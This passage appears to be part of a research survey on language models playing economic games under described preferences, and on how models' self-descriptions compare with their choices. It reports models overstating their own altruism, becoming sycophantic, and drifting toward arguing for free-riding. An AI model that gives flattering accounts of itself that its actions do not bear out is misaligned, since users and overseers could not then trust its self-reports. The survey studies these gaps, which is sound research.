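GPT-5 ranged from no cooperation to nearly full cooperation with friendly partners, depending on the description, and it was harder to exploit than GPT-4o. Han and colleagues' models are also recent, but most of them reversed the roles in at least some games, so a newer model does not necessarily play a described character better. Several of these models are small and cheap, so size may matter as much as release date. The kind of prompt may matter more than either, since Sakai and colleagues used long descriptions with plainly labelled moves, while Han and colleagues used three-word roles in an ambiguous story.

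The other possibility is that a model's default behaviour overrides the description. Defaults differ enough to mislead an experimenter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models and found average cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the final round, Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time, whereas Google's newest models, which had cooperated until then, always defected.

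Default cooperation also fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's. The OpenAI series ends with a small model, so part of its fall may reflect size. An experimenter who compares an old and a new model in the same role can easily mistake a change in default cooperation for a better or worse grasp of the role, unless both models also play without a role.

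Sakai and colleagues measured the models' default behaviour as a baseline, and their results suggest that a role prompt can overcome default cooperativeness. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated readily with friendly partners by default, but did not cooperate at all when given the disagreeable description.

The evidence for payoff-seeking is stronger. The highly agreeable GPT-5 was supposed to put other people's well-being first, but it remained cautious with defectors. Sakai and colleagues interpret this as strategic skill. It could equally be a failure to act on the description, because the same prompt also included an instruction to get as many points as possible, much like Phelps and Russell's. GPT-5 followed the selfish description completely and the altruistic one only partly, as it would if it were compromising between the role and that instruction.

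Reasoning could shift this balance. Sakai and colleagues relate GPT-5's last-round defections to earlier findings that models with explicit reasoning make more self-interested choices, although they had set its reasoning to the minimum. Han and colleagues likewise used a version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off. No published experiment seems to have had a current model reason at length while playing a described character in a repeated dilemma. Longer reasoning might help the model work out what a philanthropist would do with these payoffs and this partner, or it might lead the model to give more weight to the instruction to earn points than to the role.

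## One-shot and sequential games with described preferences

In a repeated game, a model can play out of character because it misunderstood the character or because it lost track of its partner's moves. In a one-shot game, the model reads a description and some payoffs and makes a single choice, which removes the second possibility. A sequential game can come close to this if the experimenter describes the earlier moves and asks only for the next one.

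Researchers can judge a model's success in several ways. The loosest standard requires only that a generous description produce more generosity than a selfish one. A stricter standard requires the amount of generosity to match the description, which needs a benchmark such as the weight *a* on the other player's payoff. Researchers who want models to stand in for human subjects instead look for behaviour that resembles people's. These standards can conflict, since a model that exactly follows "you only care about your own payoff" meets the first two, but few people are that selfish.

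### Choosing between two allocations

In the simplest tests, the model chooses between two ways to divide some money. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used six of these dictator games from Charness and Rabin and gave the model one of three descriptions: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff". Their first draft used versions of GPT-3, which they now regard as hopelessly out of date. The February 2026 revision uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, with 100 plays of each game under each description.

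In one example, the player can take 600 and leave 400 for the other person, or take 300 and leave 700. Fairness and self-interest both favour the first option, while someone who cares only about the total is indifferent, since both options add up to 1,000. Identifying which description a model is following therefore requires comparing its choices across several games.

Without a description, Llama 3 leaned towards its own payoff and the other three models towards the larger total. With one, all four followed it almost perfectly, but this was an easy test because these descriptions almost state the rule for choosing, unlike Phelps and Russell's role prompts. The main exceptions came from DeepSeek and Llama 3, which did not choose the more equal option in one game when told to care only about fairness. That option was also spiteful, and all of Charness and Rabin's subjects rejected it, so the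 two models behaved more like people by departing from the letter of their instructions.

None of these single-minded characters plays like the average person, but a mixture of them can come closer. Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture whose combined choices best matched the human ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, the best mixture was 44% players who care about the total and 56% who care about themselves. Only GPT-4o's mixture included any fairness players, at 10%. The researchers then tested the mixtures on new two-stage games, in which one player either settles the split or leaves the choice to the other. The mixtures' average squared error against human choices was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without a description. A population in which everyone chooses selfishly half the time would produce the same averages, so these results don't show that half of people are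 selfish.

Horton and colleagues did not include an altruist who puts the other player first. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, did. They told three OpenAI models to prefer equality, the joint income, their own income or the other player's income. One option suited each preference:

- equality: $300 each
- joint income: $700 in total, split into $400 and $300
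- own income: $500 for the dictator and $100 for the recipient
- other player's income: $100 for the dictator and $500 for the recipient

(The paper swaps the last two, evidently by mistake.) Each model chose between the option that suited its preference and each of the other three, ten times per pair. The table shows how many of the 30 choices matched the preference.

| Preference | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
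|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Joint income | 12 | 29 | 29 |
| Own income | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Other player's income | 1 | 24 | 30 |

When told to be an altruist, text-davinci-003 made the matching choice only once, whereas guessing would have produced about 15 matches. It almost always picked the option that paid it more, as it would have done if it had ignored the instruction and acted selfishly. Fan and colleagues think the model muddled the numbers, as it did in a sample answer, but random muddle should push the score towards 15. In its sample answer, GPT-3.5 made the subtler mistake of assuming that the option with the larger joint income must also be best for the recipient. GPT-4 made no mistakes as an altruist, so the difficulty had disappeared by 2023, at least under this wording.

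Each preference in this experiment was worded in only one way, so the results may depend on that wording. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that slight changes to a prompt significantly affect models' decisions. It also argues that the characters and scenarios in earlier dictator games do not necessarily resemble everyday use.

### Greedy, fair and selfless bargainers

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used a version with $10 at stake and up to five rounds. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer made another, and after five rejections both players got nothing. Each player was greedy, fair or selfless, which gave nine pairings. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini,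 Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

The experiment also varied how the players reasoned before each move. Some reasoned step by step, and some did no explicit reasoning. The rest used *theory of mind*, which means reasoning about the beliefs, desires and intentions of themselves, the other player or both. The experiment ran ten games per combination, for a total of 2,700.

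Proposers had to label each offer on a scale from very greedy to very generous. For their opening offers, greedy proposers chose a greedy label in 896 of 899 games (nearly 100%), fair proposers chose the fair label in 848 of 900 (94%), and selfless proposers chose a generous label in 740 of 899 (82%).

These counts show what the proposers called their offers. To assess the amounts, Yadav and colleagues set targets: a greedy proposer should open by keeping at least $7, a fair one $5 and a selfless one at most $3. They based the first two on human experiments, but people rarely bargain selflessly, so they mirrored the greedy target for the selfless one. Greedy and selfless openings missed their targets by similar amounts, on average 62 and 58 cents more than fair openings did.

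Yadav and colleagues also conclude that theory of mind brings play closer to human norms, but the evidence for this is weak for opening offers. Proposers who used theory of mind came 12 to 16 cents closer to their targets than those who reasoned step by step, but proposers who did no reasoning also came 14 cents closer. The difference may therefore come from step-by-step reasoning making offers worse. Most effects of the reasoning method also did not hold up in a second analysis, which accounted for the similarity between games played under the same conditions.

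The October 2026 revision also withdraws the original paper's claim that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they abandoned their greedy strategy. The original analysis had compared real offers with combinations of character and strategy that never occurred.

### Greed that gives way at the deadline

A small follow-up in the same revision tested four newer models as greedy and selfless proposers: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greedy proposers often finished with about half the money, which Yadav and colleagues take as a sign that the models stop following the description. They argue the same about the six earlier models, whose greedy proposers settled for 60 to 64% on average.

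But their target of 70% applies to the opening offer, and these figures are final shares. In the follow-up, greedy proposers met the opening target in every condition with every model. Claude Opus 4.8 demanded an average of about $7.50 from a fair responder, was rejected four times, and agreed to $5 only in the last round, when another rejection would have left both with nothing. From a selfless responder, it took about $9 in the first round. A greedy person who understood the game could well behave the same way.

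The selfless proposers sometimes missed their target from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 nano all kept too much in some conditions, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. The size of these differences is uncertain with ten games per condition, but the pattern matches the main experiment, where models were worse at acting on the label "selfless" than on "greedy".

### Why "selfless" is harder to follow

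Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes models too cooperative to play either extreme fully. They have no direct evidence for this, since they did not test any models without such training. The explanation also predicts that greedy openings would be too mild, but in the follow-up they were not.

A difference in meaning between the words could explain more. "Greedy" means wanting as much as possible, but "selfless" could mean giving everything away or merely not favouring oneself, and someone who takes it in the second sense will offer an equal split. Phelps and Russell's dictator games fit this reading, since their selfish characters gave almost nothing while their altruists usually gave half. GPT-4's 30 correct choices in Fan and colleagues' experiment also fit, because the prompt removed the ambiguity by telling the model to maximise the other player's income.

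"Selfless" is even less clear when it describes a responder. When Claude Opus 4.8 played both sides without explicit reasoning, the selfless proposer offered the entire $10. The selfless responder refused it four times and accepted in the last round. Refusing gives the proposer nothing and risks leaving both players with nothing, even though it looks modest.

Some failures happen simply because the model confuses which player gets which amount. Of ten games between a selfless and a greedy GPT-5.4 nano, both playing without explicit reasoning, only three ended in a deal. The reported averages imply that in those three games the "selfless" proposer opened by keeping all $10 and the "greedy" responder accepted immediately. In the other seven, the greedy responder turned down about $6 or more round after round. Both players seem to have read the split backwards at times. In the main experiment,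 selfless proposers labelled five opening offers "very greedy" even though these were as generous as the ones they called very generous. Yadav and colleagues agree that these were probably labelling mistakes.

Reasoning about both players' minds had opposite effects on two of the models. GPT-5.4 nano's selfless openings met the target with this reasoning but missed it by $1.40 to $3.50 without it, perhaps because writing out each player's wishes helped the model track the amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's selfless openings missed by at most 30 cents without the reasoning and by $1.10 to $1.90 with it. The reasoning may have led it to choose a split that it predicted the other player would accept.

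The asymmetry did not appear in Phelps and Russell's repeated games, where selfish characters strayed at least as far from constant defection as altruists did from constant cooperation. But a selfish player can have good reasons to cooperate in a repeated game, so this is a less direct test of whether the model understood the word "selfish".

### Social value orientation as an angle

Words such as "greedy" and "selfless" describe only a few levels of generosity. *Social value orientation* (SVO) measures, as an angle, how much weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own. An experimenter can use it to describe many levels of generosity and check whether the model's choices change gradually too.

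The usual test, the slider measure, has six items. In each one, the person picks one of nine ways to divide points with someone else. One item runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. The score comes from the average amounts over all six choices:

angle = arctan [(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)]

The formula subtracts 50 because the options lie on straight lines between points on a circle centred at 50 points for each player. If a player could choose any point on that circle, the utility "own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff" would be highest in the direction that rises by *a* for every unit to the right, so the tangent of the angle would equal *a*. An angle of 0° means indifference to the partner's payoff, 45° means equal weight on both payoffs, and −45° means the player would give up a point to take one from the partner.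 The standard categories convert as follows.

| Category | Angle | Approximate weight *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | Below −0.21 |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.41 to 1.55 |
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | Above 1.55 |

The conversion is approximate because people choose from nine options on a line, not from the whole circle. For example, someone who gives both payoffs equal weight should score 45°, but all nine options in the item above have almost the same total, so they score 37° if they break the tie in their own favour. Someone who always picks the most equal option also scores 37°, so two people with different motives can have the same angle.

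Several studies use the scale to describe players to a model. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) bases its descriptions of leaders on it, from competitive to altruistic, but replaces one partner's payoff with the group's average. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave models an explanation of the measure and an angle, then had them play Port of Mars, a group game in which players must maintain a shared habitat while pursuing their own goals. As expected, players with higher angles spent more on the habitat, and players with selfish angles far more often asked for more in trades than they offered. But 81% of the simulated games ended in survival, significantly more than in recent studies of people.

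### The centipede games

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested graded descriptions against detailed human data. They used two versions of the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass. Taking ends the game and gives that player 75% of the pot and the other player 25%. Passing gives the other player the next turn. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If nobody has taken after six turns, both players get nothing in the zero-end game and 140 points each in the fair-end game.

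If one player passes and the other takes on the next turn, the player who passed gets less than they would have by taking, but the two players' combined payoff is larger. The last column below, calculated from the payoffs, shows how large *a* must be for passing to be worthwhile when the player expects the other to take next.

| Turn | Taker gets | Other player gets | Passing is better if *a* exceeds |
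|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 120 | 40 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 6, fair end | 180 | 60 | 0.50 |

At turn 6 of the zero-end game, passing destroys the whole pot, so altruists should take too. In either game, two players who care only about points, and know this about each other, will stop at turn 1, by the same backward reasoning as in the six-round prisoner's dilemma.

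The eight models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5 (27B and 9B). All played without reasoning. Saponara and colleagues described each turn to the model as if play had reached it, and recorded the probability the model assigned to taking. Half the prompts told the model it was a participant, and the other half asked it, as an expert on human behaviour, to predict what a participant would do.

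Without a described preference, the models differed greatly. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen were nearly certain to take on most turns. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took from turn 3 onwards. Most models played the two games similarly, whereas people in the original experiment played differently depending on the ending.

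The researchers then gave each model 56 preference profiles from that experiment. Each profile contained a person's six slider choices, the resulting angle and the category name, along with an instruction to act accordingly. To simulate the whole group, they averaged the model's answers, weighting each profile by how common it was among the human players.

### Right direction, uncertain amount

Higher angles made the models less likely to take at every turn except the last turn of the zero-end game. On that turn, the chance of taking rose slightly, as it should, because passing would hurt both players. The table gives the chance of taking at two angles common among the human players, 8° (individualistic) and 37° (prosocial). The figures come from the curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models together.

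| Turn | Zero end, 8° | Zero end, 37° | Fair end, 8° | Fair end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

Taking also became more common as the game went on, with some exceptions at turns 4 and 6. This fits the weights in the earlier table, which rise from turn 1 to turn 5.

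It is harder to say whether the models changed their play by the right amount. An angle of 8° corresponds to a weight of about 0.14, and 37° to about 0.75. If each player expected the other to take on the next turn, a player with an angle of 8° should take at every turn, and one with an angle of 37° should pass at every turn up to the fifth. The models' rates of taking at those turns differed by only about 6 to 35 percentage points between the two angles.

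However, that benchmark depends on what the player expects the other player to do. If the other player passes more than one time in seven, a selfish player does better on average by passing at turn 1 and trying to take 90 points at turn 3 than by taking 30 immediately. The models may therefore have rarely taken at turn 1 because they reasonably expected the other player to pass, not because they failed to be selfish. Saponara and colleagues did not ask the models what they expected. Without that information, an experimenter cannot tell whether a model responded weakly to the description or responded strongly but trusted the other player.

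The smooth curves also don't prove that the models' play changes gradually with the angle. A model that responded only to the words "individualistic" and "prosocial" would change its play abruptly at 22.45°, but the fitted curve would still slope gently because the method allows no other shape. Removing the category name from the prompt, or comparing several angles within one category, would show whether the models use the more detailed information.

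### Likeness to people

To measure how closely the models resembled people, Saponara and colleagues compared the models' chance of taking at each turn with the human rate and averaged the six differences. In the fair-end game, the profiles reduced this error by 36% on average, and the mean error fell from 0.46 to 0.28. In the zero-end game, they reduced it by 25% on average, and the mean error fell from 0.32 to 0.24. The improvement may be larger in the fair-end game only because the error started higher. Qwen3.5 27B in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4 Mini in the fair-end game had the lowest errors, at about 0.1.

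In the zero-end game, a player who tossed a coin at every turn would still have come closer to human behaviour than all but those two models. In the fair-end game, the coin beat only Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano. A coin does well on this measure because it can't be wrong by more than 0.5 at any turn, whereas a model that takes with certainty can be wrong by almost 1. Much of the remaining error therefore probably comes from overconfidence, since most of these models hardly vary in their choices, unlike people given the same payoffs. The coin is still a poor model of people because it would not respond to a change in preferences or in the ending.

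A good fit didn't require much understanding of the game, either. The researchers gave the models the comprehension questions from the human experiment. Most models had a better than 97% chance of answering them all correctly, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B had less than a 23% chance. The two GPT models almost always failed a question about how many points player two receives after passing at turn 2 if player one then takes. Player two needs that number to judge how much they could lose by passing. Yet GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most human-like play in the fair-end game and was one of the two models that did better than the coin in the zero-end game. It may have learned that prosocial people tend to pass without working out what passing does in this game. That is enough to predict an average, but it could fail in a game where passing hurts the other player.

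### Scores without a described preference

Saponara and colleagues also had the models complete the slider measure themselves, with no profile in the prompt. The average scores fell between 8° and 37°, within the range of the most common human scores, but they depended on details that shouldn't matter. Models tended to score higher when predicting a participant's choices than when choosing as one. GPT-5.4 changed the most, from self-interested to prosocial, when the options were in their standard order. Reversing the order of the nine options, which leaves the choice unchanged, lowered the average scores of Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano but raised GPT-5.4's.

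Saponara and colleagues also found no relation across the eight models between a model's own angle and how long it let the centipede games run by default. Eight models are too few to rule out a weak relation, but the same models readily changed their play when the prompt supplied someone else's angle.

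## What models say of themselves compared with what they choose

Saponara and colleagues found that a model's SVO score changed with the wording of the test and had no visible link to the model's default play. Other researchers ask a model how altruistic it is. Its answer is a *stated disposition*, a term that also covers the intentions and reasons a model gives for its moves. A questionnaire costs much less to run than hundreds of games, so it would be a convenient substitute if models' choices matched their answers.

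### Comparing answers with choices

In a paired design, the same model fills in a questionnaire and makes a set of choices, and the researcher compares the two scores. Suppose three models describe themselves as 90%, 80% and 70% altruistic, but choose the altruistic option 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. Every model overstates its altruism by 30 points, but the correlation across models is 1, on a scale from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two scores rise and fall together. The researcher could still use the questionnaire to identify the most altruistic model. If the models had instead chosen the altruistic option 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the average gap would be zero and the correlation −1.

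Neither figure shows whether one model's choices change when its self-description changes. Testing that requires varying something, such as the role prompt, and measuring both scores in the same model each time. This comparison is the most useful one for anyone who wants to check a role prompt by asking the model, in character, to describe itself.

People's self-reports are also imperfect guides to their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human studies in which broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to do a specific thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. Squaring these correlations shows that traits rarely account for more than 4% of the variation in behaviour, and intentions for about 22%. For social dilemmas, Saponara and colleagues cite two meta-analyses,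 from 2009 and 2018, in support of a broad consensus that people with higher SVO scores cooperate more. But SVO is a demanding standard for a questionnaire to meet, because the score comes from choices about dividing points and so is already a small sample of behaviour.

### Claimed and chosen altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models three tests of altruism. The first adapted the implicit association test, which uses people's reaction times to detect attitudes they may not admit to. Reaction times mean little for a language model, so Andric had the models sort 32 words, half positive (such as "generous") and half negative (such as "greedy"), into "self-interest" and "other-interest". The score is the share of positive words assigned to other-interest plus the share of negative words assigned to self-interest, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and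 the models averaged 0.87.

This result provides little evidence about attitudes. "Generous" means attentive to others' interests and "greedy" means the opposite, so a model that knew these meanings but had no preferences would score close to 1. Andric acknowledges that the test measures associations between words rather than unconscious attitudes.

The second test had 17 scenarios with two options each. In one, the model could keep $100 or donate all of it. In another, it could split $10 anonymously as $10 and $0 or as $5 and $5. Andric removed a balanced third option after a pilot in which every model chose it every time. Each model answered each scenario three times. In the third test, the models rated 15 statements about themselves from 1 to 7, and Andric converted the ratings to a percentage.

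| Model | Self-rated altruism | Altruistic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 models | 77.5% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% |

The models' self-reported altruism was on average 11.9 points higher than the altruism in their choices, and for 18 of the 24 it was more than five points higher. Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap". The three newest flagship models in the table, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, had gaps of four to nine points.

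However, the two percentages measure different things. Converting a rating of 6 out of 7 for "I usually encourage small favours" to 83% does not make it a prediction that the model will choose the altruistic option in 83% of scenarios. The size of the gap also depends on which scenarios Andric chose. In one, the choice is between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger, and a careful adviser could recommend waiting without being selfish. Easier scenarios would have narrowed or reversed the gap.

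A tendency to agree with any statement could also inflate the self-ratings. Agreement counts as selfish for only three of the 15 statements, so a model that gave every statement the top rating would score 80%, close to the actual average. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because 13 models scored above 80%, which requires rating the selfish statements lower, on average, than the altruistic ones.

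The correlation across models was 0.36, which is higher than the usual human figure for broad traits. With only 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, which includes both no relation and one stronger than the human figure for intentions. Andric concludes that what models say about their values doesn't predict what they will do, which is a stronger claim than these data support.

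Both tests also involve advice, since many of the statements describe what the model recommends to users, and in the scenarios it advises a friend. This makes the tests more comparable than they first appear, but less informative about social dilemmas, because the model gives up nothing of its own, not even the hypothetical dollars it gives up in Phelps and Russell's games.

### Personas that change the answers

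In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a role prompt changes both a model's self-description and its behaviour. They first tested 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without personas, and looked for the links between traits and behaviour that psychologists expect in people. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links ran in the expected direction.

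They then gave the models personas built from trait keywords. An agreeable persona should have made a model more sycophantic, or more inclined to adopt the user's opinion. The researchers measured this by asking for its view on a moral dilemma, then asking again after stating an opposing opinion. A persona with strong self-control should have made a model more cautious in a card game where the player chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties.

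The analysis tested how well a questionnaire score or a behaviour score predicted whether the prompt contained the persona. When a model's agreeableness score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that it had the agreeable persona were at least 37 times as high. When its sycophancy score was one standard deviation higher, those odds were 0.95 to 1.4 times as high, depending on the persona's wording. The self-control persona also clearly changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

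Neither task is a social dilemma, because nobody gains or loses money in the sycophancy task and the card game has no other player. An agreeable character could reasonably be kind to people and still keep its own view of a moral dilemma. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a philanthropist prompt would fail to produce cooperation, and in Sakai and colleagues' games a character's described agreeableness clearly did affect cooperation. The experiment shows only that a model that answers a personality questionnaire in character may not act in character, so the questionnaire cannot replace the game as a check on a role prompt.

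Sakai and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. GPT-4o and GPT-5 rated themselves as almost equally agreeable, yet they treated the random player very differently when given no description.

### One conversation or two

A questionnaire can also influence the behaviour it is meant to predict. If a model has just written that it intends to be cautious, that statement is part of the text it uses to produce its next move, much like a role prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, tested this by giving 11 models the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones.

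They also replaced questions about broad traits with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. For each task, they ran every model under 54 combinations of settings and calculated the correlation within each model. The table shows the average correlation for one measure per task, which is the model's attitude for the honesty task and its intention for the other two.

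| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour, even in the same conversation. The specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, but for sycophancy this was true only when the model could see its answers. The models gave fairly similar answers in both set-ups, but their sycophancy changed, and in some models, such as the largest Qwen, it nearly reversed.

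These correlations are only loosely comparable with the human figures. They measure whether one model's behaviour changes along with its answers as the settings change, whereas the human figures compare the behaviour of people with stronger and weaker intentions. The questionnaires also presented a policy for the model to evaluate, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about. Part of the agreement within a conversation could therefore arise because the questionnaire suggested the policy.

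In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between their answers and their behaviour. The researchers then tried 30 character descriptions to see whether a definite identity would make the two match. In three quarters of the model-task combinations, the answers became more stable from one conversation to the other, but none of the other nine models began to behave in line with its answers.

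None of these tasks was a social dilemma either, but their results matter for designing one. If a model fills in an altruism questionnaire and then plays the prisoner's dilemma in the same conversation, a match between its answers and its choices may only show that it can stay consistent with what it has just written.

### Is the questionnaire at fault?

One objection is that personality questionnaires were made for people. A person rating the statement "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can draw on a lifetime of memories. A model may have nothing comparable, and its answer could depend on the wording or the order of the options, as it did with the SVO test. If so, the questionnaire would not have measured a disposition, and a mismatch with behaviour would not show that the model misrepresents one.

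*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this objection with 300 new questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers were very stable across runs and fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then had 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests on the same five qualities.

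The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09. Guardedness is the most informative trait because its human ratings were the most reliable, and its correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it far more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

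Unfamiliar human vocabulary therefore can't explain the whole mismatch, but a weaker form of the objection still holds. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios in which the model picked one of four responses, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. Even when a model's answers are stable, the questionnaire may measure only how the model answers that type of question.

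*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its scenarios from the questionnaire's statements, so the two matched even more closely. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most acted impulsively in more than half of the scenarios.

The objection matters a lot for how to describe the mismatch, because words like "overconfidence" and "virtue signaling" suggest that the model has a self-image it fails to live up to, and none of these studies shows that it has one. But the objection doesn't help a company that chooses a model for negotiations because it scored as cooperative on a questionnaire. If the score predicts little about how the model will negotiate, it has misled the company, whether the questionnaire missed the model's disposition or the model has none.

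### Predicting a character's trust

Researchers can also ask a model to predict how characters will behave before it plays them. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, using a trust game in which the player could send any part of $10 instead of all or nothing. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024.

The researchers first studied a simulated population of 50 characters who differed in age, education, politics, personality and other attributes. In one version, they asked the model to rank the levels of an attribute by how trusting people at each level are. In another, they described the game before asking the same question. In a third, they asked for the average and spread of the dollar amounts people at each level would send. The model then played every character, and they compared its predicted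 ranking with the ranking from the game. The table shows the median correlation across nine attributes.

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, with the game's rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game did not help. Mannekote and colleagues also conclude that asking about dollars produces more accurate rankings, but the medians support this only for Gemma. All these correlations are rough because most attributes have few levels. US citizenship has only two, so a random guess has a 50% chance of a perfect score.

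The models were worse at predicting how much an attribute would matter. All three correctly predicted how openness to experience would order the amounts sent. But in their dollar predictions, the share of the variation due to openness differed from its share in the actual games by about 55 percentage points. In general, their dollar predictions showed larger differences between characters than the games did.

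The researchers then added beliefs to the role prompt. When these were the model's own predictions, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. The improvement in the Llama models resembles the agreement that Kocielnik and colleagues found within a single conversation, since in both cases the model had its own earlier statement in context when it chose.

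When researchers imposed beliefs on the three models, none followed them closely. The researchers altered each model's predictions slightly, so that the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.80 with the original, and told the model to play accordingly. The correlation between the imposed ranking and actual play was 0.30 for the larger Llama, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for the smaller Llama. With more heavily altered beliefs, the correlations were 0.20, 0.14 and 0.40. A researcher who tells one of these models that older people are more generous therefore cannot assume that its older characters will send more money.

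The researchers had the model forecast what an individual character would send over six rounds to a partner who always returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5, or everything the partner had if that was less. The partner's behaviour was known in advance, so the model only had to predict its own behaviour. Its forecasts generally became less accurate for later rounds, though the smaller Llama's did not get worse with the two more generous partners. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length could be more consistent, but there seems to be no newer test of this design.

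### Reasons, plans and promises

The reason a model gives just before a move nearly always matches the move. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) examined 12,600 pieces of reasoning by honest agents in a stag hunt and found that only 29 (0.2%) contradicted the move that followed. In one, a DeepSeek model reasoned that hunting the stag was the safest choice and then chose the hare.

Such close agreement doesn't show that the reason produced the move, because a model may be justifying a choice it would have made anyway. An experimenter could test this by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the move changes too. The experiment with imposed beliefs is a rough version of that test, and in it the models mostly did not play according to those beliefs.

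Stated reasons can still help to interpret cooperation. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), an early study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, searched a GPT model's stated reasons for signs of altruism and of reputation building (cooperating now so that the other player will cooperate later). Both motives produce the same moves until the last round. The study also looked for mistaken reasons to cooperate in the last round, such as fear of retaliation when no rounds remain. Cooperation for such reasons would look like altruism to someone who saw only the moves.

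The reasons a model gives early in a game are a poorer guide to its later moves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, an o1-mini agent first joined a group whose members could punish each other, saying it could influence the group for the better. After other members punished it, the agent gave reasons for avoiding that group, and by round six it was arguing for free-riding. Its reasons matched its choices at the time, but its first reason did not indicate that it would later defend free-riding.

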